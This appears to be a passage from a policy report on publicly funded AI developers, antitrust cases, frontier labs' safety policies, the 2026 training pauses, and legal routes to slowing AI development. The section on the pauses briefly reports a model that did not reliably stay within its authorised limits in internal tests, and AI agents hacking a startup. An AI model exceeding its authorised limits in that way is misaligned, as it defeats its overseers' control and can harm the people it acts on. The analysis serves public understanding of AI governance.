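EUROPA passes the base-model test if it trains its model from scratch. Because it uses public machines, it does not depend on American cloud companies, but it still depends on American chips. Blogspan's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* names Nvidia as a technical partner. The new Finnish machine uses AMD processors, so a project that ran on it could at least avoid depending on Nvidia.

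### Gigafactories without enough customers

The EU's largest plan is to build up to seven "gigafactories", data centres that European researchers and companies could use to train and run AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, giving the seven together at least 600,000. The headline budget is €30 billion, of which DW says €10 billion would come from the EU and its members and €20 billion from private investors. The public money would pay for computing time, so that governments become the sites' first large customers.

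Only about €1 billion from the EU for the AI gigafactories is firm. Eighteen of the 27 member governments have pledged about €3 billion in total, while the Netherlands and others said they had no room in their budgets, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. In November the organisers extended one of the bid deadlines to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

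Potential bidders also doubt that enough customers exist. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews with unnamed participants, says that very few European companies want to rent machines to train their own models. The rules require an equal split between training models and running them, but the experts interviewed put demand at about 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. This evidence is second-hand, and the participants may be bargaining for better terms. If they are right, Europe has so few frontier developers mainly because companies lack customers, capital or both, rather than computing power, and cheaper machines would solve only part of the problem.

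The gigafactories would not necessarily make developers more independent of one another either. Two developers that train in the same gigafactory would share a supplier, although a European one. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

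### Small bets on new methods

Germany is funding a search for new AI methods instead of copying the leading developers. In July 2026 SPRIND (2026), its agency for breakthrough innovation, picked ten teams from five countries to share €125 million. Each gets up to €3 million at first, at most six go on to the next stage, and a team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million in total. SPRIND takes no shares in return. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* reports that up to three winners could then get as much as €1 billion in further funding, and that the agency told applicants to leap past OpenAI with a different kind of system rather than try to catch up.

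This programme most resembles the small energy grants that Howell studied. It also fits Bengio's argument for variety better than the Korean and EU programmes do, since a system built in a new way is less likely to share the flaws of the leading systems. Most of the ten teams will probably fail. A team that succeeds would then need billions, and it could lose its independence by raising the money privately.

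Other countries spread smaller sums more widely or support a single national company:

- Japan's GENIAC programme has paid part of the computing costs of dozens of companies and universities since 2024. Most of them train small or specialised models.
- India approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, which rents out subsidised chips. The start-up Sarvam received 4,096 Nvidia processors for six months to train a model for Indian languages.
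- Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024 to buy computing power at a new Canadian data centre. An American company, CoreWeave, was to build it.
- Switzerland's federal universities and national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on public machines with Nvidia chips, and published the training data and methods as well as the weights.
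- In the United States, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised $152 million in 2025 to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, for open models. A pilot version of the National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, much of it donated by technology companies.
- Beijing's city government pays 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year towards the computing costs of AI companies, and Qian and colleagues report similar schemes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu.

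Canada's support for Cohere shows that backing one developer can end with fewer independent developers. In April 2026 Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, a German company that had been one of Europe's best-known hopes for an independent developer. The merger may have created a stronger competitor, but the Canadian and German governments, which each wanted a national developer, now depend on the same company.

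The Swiss and American models are far from the frontier, but they help safety research because outsiders can study exactly how training shaped them, which is not possible with a commercial model.

### What the main programmes bought

| Programme | Support | Recipients | Result so far | Base model and chips | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean contest | About $30 million of computing a team for the second half of 2026 | Five teams at first, three left | Best model ranked tenth in the world, but its maker is out | Own base models required, Nvidia chips | Own training from scratch; experts and users score the models |
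| South Korean frontier project | $3.5 billion, to be matched privately | One lead developer | Not yet begun | Nvidia chips | Matching private money |
| EU Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of shared supercomputers for a year | EUROPA | No model yet | New model, American chips | Open release, 24 languages, compliance with EU law |
| SPRIND | €125 million | Ten teams | Work began in July 2026 | New methods encouraged | Progress reviews |
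| Canada's support for Cohere | Up to C$240 million | Cohere | Models for businesses, behind the frontier | Own base models, Nvidia chips | Use of a Canadian data centre |
| Apertus | Time on a public supercomputer | Swiss public institutions | Largest model has 70 billion parameters, far behind the frontier | Own base model, Nvidia chips | Full publication of data and methods |

The conditions mostly concern openness, language and national origin. Compliance with the EU's AI Act comes closest to a safety condition, but any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to comply anyway. In the Korean contest, the ministry said LG's model had scored well for reliability and risk management, which gives developers some reason to work on them. South Korea has not yet run the tender for its frontier project, so it could still require the winner to accept outside inspection and to join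 any common limit on the speed of AI development. These two conditions would do the most to offset the danger of racing.

Most of these programmes also favour open weights. That adds little risk of misuse as long as Chinese companies have already published better models. It would add much more if a programme produced a frontier model, because publishing the weights would give outsiders a capability they could not otherwise get.

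### Competition cases

Competition authorities have examined the ties between AI developers and technology companies but have mostly left them in place. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the investors had gained shares of revenue, rights to consultation or exclusive use, and access to sensitive technical information. The developers also had to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, but the study did not end any of the partnerships. According to press reports, the FTC has been investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI business since late 2024.

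Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic under merger law. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because it thought Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The European Commission had also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

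Those decisions may be legally correct and still overlook losses of independence that matter for safety. Merger rules generally apply when one company gains control or decisive influence over another, but a developer can lose much of its independence well before that, for example by relying on one supplier for most of its computing power.

Inflection, one of the leading laboratories on Vipra and Korinek's 2023 list, is a clearer loss. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and paid to license its models. The CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it, because it considered Inflection too weak a competitor for its loss to matter. That is reasonable under competition law, but an authority that assesses each weak developer separately could allow all of them to disappear. A government that wanted to keep Inflection independent would also have had to fund it,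 because the company was running out of money.

The Google search case has led to stronger measures. In August 2024 the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in search, partly by paying phone and browser makers to make it the default. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell both its browser, Chrome, and its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped the demand about AI stakes in March 2025. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine or its AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make it sell Chrome.

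These remedies could make it easier for other AI assistants to reach customers. Difficulty reaching customers kept newcomers out of the telephone equipment market after 1956. The remedies would most help companies that already have a good assistant, such as OpenAI, and they do not reduce the cost of training a model. In late 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into similar obstacles, examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act and whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp.

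### The budgets compared with one company's spending

None of these programmes or cases has yet added an independent frontier developer. The best candidate is Motif, but it had public computing power for only about half a year before the government dropped it, so its success may owe more to its earlier work than to that support. The Korean contest probably widened the field behind the frontier. Ryu says that few Korean companies were trying to build their own models a year earlier and that the country was badly short of chips. But Vipra and Korinek expected plenty of competition there without any help.

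Money is the most obvious obstacle. The five American companies that Brookings expects to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026 will spend an average of $140 billion each, or about $384 million a day:

| Programme | Budget in dollars | Equivalent in one company's average spending |
|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's computing time (rough estimate) | $26 million | 2 hours |
| South Korean contest, second half of 2026 | $89 million | 6 hours |
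| SPRIND | $142 million | 9 hours |
| South Korean frontier project, public share | $3.5 billion | 9 days |
| EU gigafactories, planned public share | $11 billion | 30 days |
| EU gigafactories, public and private | $34 billion | 89 days |

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because these companies also build data centres to rent to customers, and a latecomer can learn from the leaders' work. Even if the average company put only a tenth of its capital spending into developing its own models, that would be $14 billion a year, four times the public money in South Korea's whole frontier project.

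South Korea's plan is large enough to pay for a serious attempt at building a competitor, but not to fund one indefinitely. With matching private money, it would have about $7 billion. If a frontier developer had fixed costs of $4 billion a year, as in the earlier examples, that would last less than two years, and by then the developer would need billions in sales or another grant.

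## How AI developers have treated safety under competition

No public programme has yet added a frontier developer, so nobody has seen how existing developers react to a subsidised rival. But the leading companies already compete closely with each other, and they publish safety policies that explain how they would respond to a less careful competitor. In 2026 some of them stopped work for safety reasons. This is the most direct evidence on whether competition makes AI developers careless, although most of it comes from the companies themselves.

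### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in a rewrite that took effect in February 2026.

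Anthropic gives its reasons in the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic, itself one of the competing developers, is making the same argument found in the race models.

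The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its promises to delay apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and they depend on what competitors are doing:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
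- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

If a subsidised developer caught up with Anthropic, Anthropic would therefore no longer be bound by the promise it makes as leader. It would still have to delay if it had strong evidence that all its competitors were careful, but such evidence becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows, just as it becomes harder to trust that every rival will stop. Requiring grant recipients to accept outside inspection would help here too. Anthropic also makes a weaker commitment to strongly consider pausing in other situations.

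*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, argues that the old promise was less firm than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic weaken its precautions if competitors did not have similar ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the admission could have forced it to pause. Version 3.0 did not reduce any protection already in place, but it replaced Anthropic's promise to protect future models against theft by governments with a recommendation for the industry.

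The rewrite is good evidence that competition affects what a company will promise, but weaker evidence that it affects what the company does, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and later delayed a training run anyway.

OpenAI has a similar clause. In April 2025 it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

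The check on overall risk is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. Criminals need only one careless developer, so if one already exists, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that relaxing its own rules on biological questions adds little risk. The same argument would not justify relaxing its control over its own models, because every uncontrolled system adds a separate danger.

### What a lead is worth

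There is little data on whether companies have shortened their safety tests. The Decoder, in its report on OpenAI's 2025 changes, mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The timing fits the race models, since OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023 and had close rivals two years later. But OpenAI also uses automated tests, which can make a review shorter without making it worse. Researchers would need to know what the testers did for each model and how long it took to tell which explanation is right.

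Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model suggests that a lead over rivals can give a developer time to be cautious. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is sceptical of Anthropic, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If a rival had been only one month behind, the same delay would have put Anthropic three months behind. This is one case, and the account comes from the company that gets the credit, but it is what one would expect if closer competition makes caution more damaging to a developer's position.

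### Precautions that rivals copied

Competitors can also copy each other's precautions. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A monopolist might also have written the first framework, but nobody could have compared it with a competitor that lacked one.

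Companies can copy weaker promises as easily as stronger ones. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to relax their own without adopting the public risk reports that came with it. The law also makes it harder to tell how much rivalry affects companies' safety practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's and Europe's new rules (OpenAI, 2026), which it would have had reason to do even without competitors.

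OpenAI and Anthropic have also each run their own safety tests on the other's models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Forethought hopes that several developers will check each other in this way. However, the two companies tested only models that were already public, so the exercise would have missed a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

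The clearest example of one company raising another's standard came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see unreleased models, which the 2025 exercise did not cover. The value of these promises depends on how much the evaluators can see and whether they can publish it.

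### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so after a security incident and a finding that a forthcoming model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said work would stay paused until it met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after the announcement.

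In September it again paused training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meanwhile, its competitor Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

OpenAI's new monitoring also raises its ongoing need for computing power by about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applies to every job, the same machines can do only about 83 per cent as much work as before (1 ÷ 1.2).

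Anthropic followed on 30 November, announcing that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to better protect its models' weights and make the models behave as intended more reliably. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

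The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in its share prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It kept releasing products in the meantime. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

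Losing six weeks to an equal rival lowers a lab's chance of winning only modestly, from 50 to about 47 per cent, if we use Gan's value for the advantage of arriving early. The safety benefit is also modest, since in his model even lasting restraint by one of three labs brings only about a quarter of the safety gain of a common rule.

The pauses show that a company with close rivals can stop, which disproves the strongest version of the race argument. But OpenAI stopped after incidents that were public and had attracted official attention. A company that responds well to a public danger may still neglect one that only its own staff know about. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary caution because no incident forced it, though both companies were then asking for rules that would bind their competitors.

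Every frontier developer has rivals, so nobody can compare these companies with one that has none. Without competitors, OpenAI might have paused for months, or it might have felt less pressure to admit that anything was wrong. The nearest substitute is to follow one company as its lead grows and shrinks. Evaluators working inside the companies could record how many days each model spent in testing, how much computing power went to safety, and how far behind the next competitor was. After several releases, researchers could see whether testing shrinks along with the lead. Until then, the public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because companies announce their pauses but have little reason to disclose the tests they skipped.

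### Proposals to slow the frontier

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on the same theme. The White House Accord followed later that month, and Amodei and OpenAI each published more detailed proposals on 30 November.

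| Document | What its authors ask for or promise | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | Evaluators inside companies, coordination on pace, and global cooperation; Anthropic commits itself only to the evaluators | Coordination would, but he sets no limit |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing | No, but the tools could help to enforce a limit |
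| White House Accord | Voluntary internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Amodei's November essay | Laws on risk assessment, audits, evaluators and safety standards, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Yes, if it becomes law |
| OpenAI's November post | Shared capability thresholds that developers may cross only with adequate safeguards | Yes, if somebody enforces it |

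Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be neither practical nor desirable. His waiting period would apply when a developer has a much more capable model and wants to use it to help build the next one. If building the next model takes 180 days, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, to 240 days, or by less if the developer makes progress with its older models in the meantime. If AI assistance cut the work to 30 days, the same wait could triple the cycle to 90 days.

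The waiting period would therefore slow development most when AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. Forethought expects the leading project to pull far ahead of its rivals at that point, so a waiting period could partly serve the same purpose as a subsidy by helping the followers keep up. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. It exempts security and safety research and decides for itself which research qualifies, which Tech Trenches complains about.

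OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could keep its score above the limit and still build a much more capable system. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

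In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. They therefore want to keep several developers and put them all under the same limits, the combination that looks best in the race models. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company mentioned the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

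Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A waiting period would cost a newcomer nothing until it had a very capable model, but audits and evaluators could be an early expense. A government could cover that expense, as well as the cost of other safety rules.

### Slowing down without breaking antitrust law

AI companies might agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law may forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

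Felstead applies this to a plan by the researchers Alaga and Schuett, in which all developers pause related work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

- If each developer decides independently to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If they sign a contract to pause together, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output.
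- If each promises the same independent auditor to pause whenever any developer's model fails, a court may still see a joint restriction, but objective tests would give them a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires them to pause, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Companies may therefore announce their own pauses and watch how others respond, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain a safe pace. They cannot safely negotiate how long to pause, how to check on each other or what happens if someone cheats, although agreeing on those details would make it easier to trust a rival.

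Competition law might allow only part of what OpenAI promises in its charter, which is to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the other project would presumably have to agree to accept its help, and together they might then have made an illegal agreement to restrict output.

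### Sharing findings, setting standards and agreeing on pace

Sharing safety findings is the easiest form of cooperation to defend. Felstead expects joint testing and incident reports to mostly survive under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 further protects joint research and testing. Courts must apply the rule of reason to companies carrying out a contract for such work, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Companies still have to be careful about what they share, because access to a rival's unreleased model may reveal when the rival plans to launch it.

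The act also covers organisations that develop technical standards, so developers could use one to agree on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. But a standard that required a two-month test before release would delay every release until at least two months after training ends. The longer the test, the more a court might suspect that the companies wanted the delay more than the results.

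Agreements on the pace of development have the least protection. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product, and Felstead concludes that the act may not cover a pause in development. He suggests an exception for pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered capability, as long as the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

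Developers can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before they cooperate. The department may reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favourable reply, the department could sue later, and so could customers or state governments. Felstead suggests that AI developers have not asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried.

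Until December 2024, American agencies' guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors that the agencies presumed to be lawful. Competitors qualified if their combined market share was no more than 20 per cent or, for joint research, if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic alone has twice that share of model sales to businesses. A subsidy for new developers could help a small group meet the research condition by increasing the number of independent laboratories outside it. But an agreement on the pace of development works best when every laboratory joins, and each one that joins leaves fewer outside to meet the condition.

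Felstead recommends new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. He also supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats, that would let companies exchange information and assistance to prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. The bill would settle most doubts about sharing findings, but it does not clearly permit a joint slowdown.

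European law makes a similar distinction. The EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that bring enough benefit to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts much joint research, and Felstead quotes its reasoning that cooperation helps most when the partners have complementary skills. The exemption generally covers competitors only up to a combined market share of 25 per cent, and it does not cover agreements that limit output or sales. The leading AI developers would therefore have to show that a joint pause itself meets the treaty's conditions, and a national authority or court could disagree.

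### The danger of sheltering a cartel

Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down AI development, because companies can profit from them even if nobody is safer. If three developers each spend $4 billion a year on training and agree to train new models half as often, they save a combined $6 billion a year, and their customers have no better product to switch to. If AI posed no danger, the same agreement would be an ordinary cartel, so an outsider could not tell from the slowdown alone whether it was a safety measure or a cartel.

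Cooperation on a safety technology can also make the technology worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The three companies' engineers had met regularly to discuss the technology. AI developers with a broad exemption from competition rules could similarly agree on a weak safety standard to avoid the expense of a better one.

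Felstead's conditions would reduce this danger, especially if independent evaluators decided when a pause began and ended. The Law Reform Institute's draft would also let the American agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption had made lawful. An exemption should probably not cover discussions of prices or customers, and should let new developers join on the same terms as established ones. Otherwise the companies could use a safety agreement to keep out a competitor that a government was subsidizing.

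Insurance could also bring developers under common rules. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues that a race for market share distorts how much developers invest in safety research. He proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The insurer could inspect them all and charge careless ones more. But an insurer owned by the leading developers could set terms that newcomers cannot afford, so it would need the same supervision as a safety agreement.

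A speed limit set by law avoids most of these problems, because developers can obey it without negotiating and the public can see the terms. But it applies only to companies under the government's jurisdiction, and Congress has not passed one. Until it does, the proposals of November 2026 leave each developer free to slow down on its own, with whatever losses it is willing to accept.
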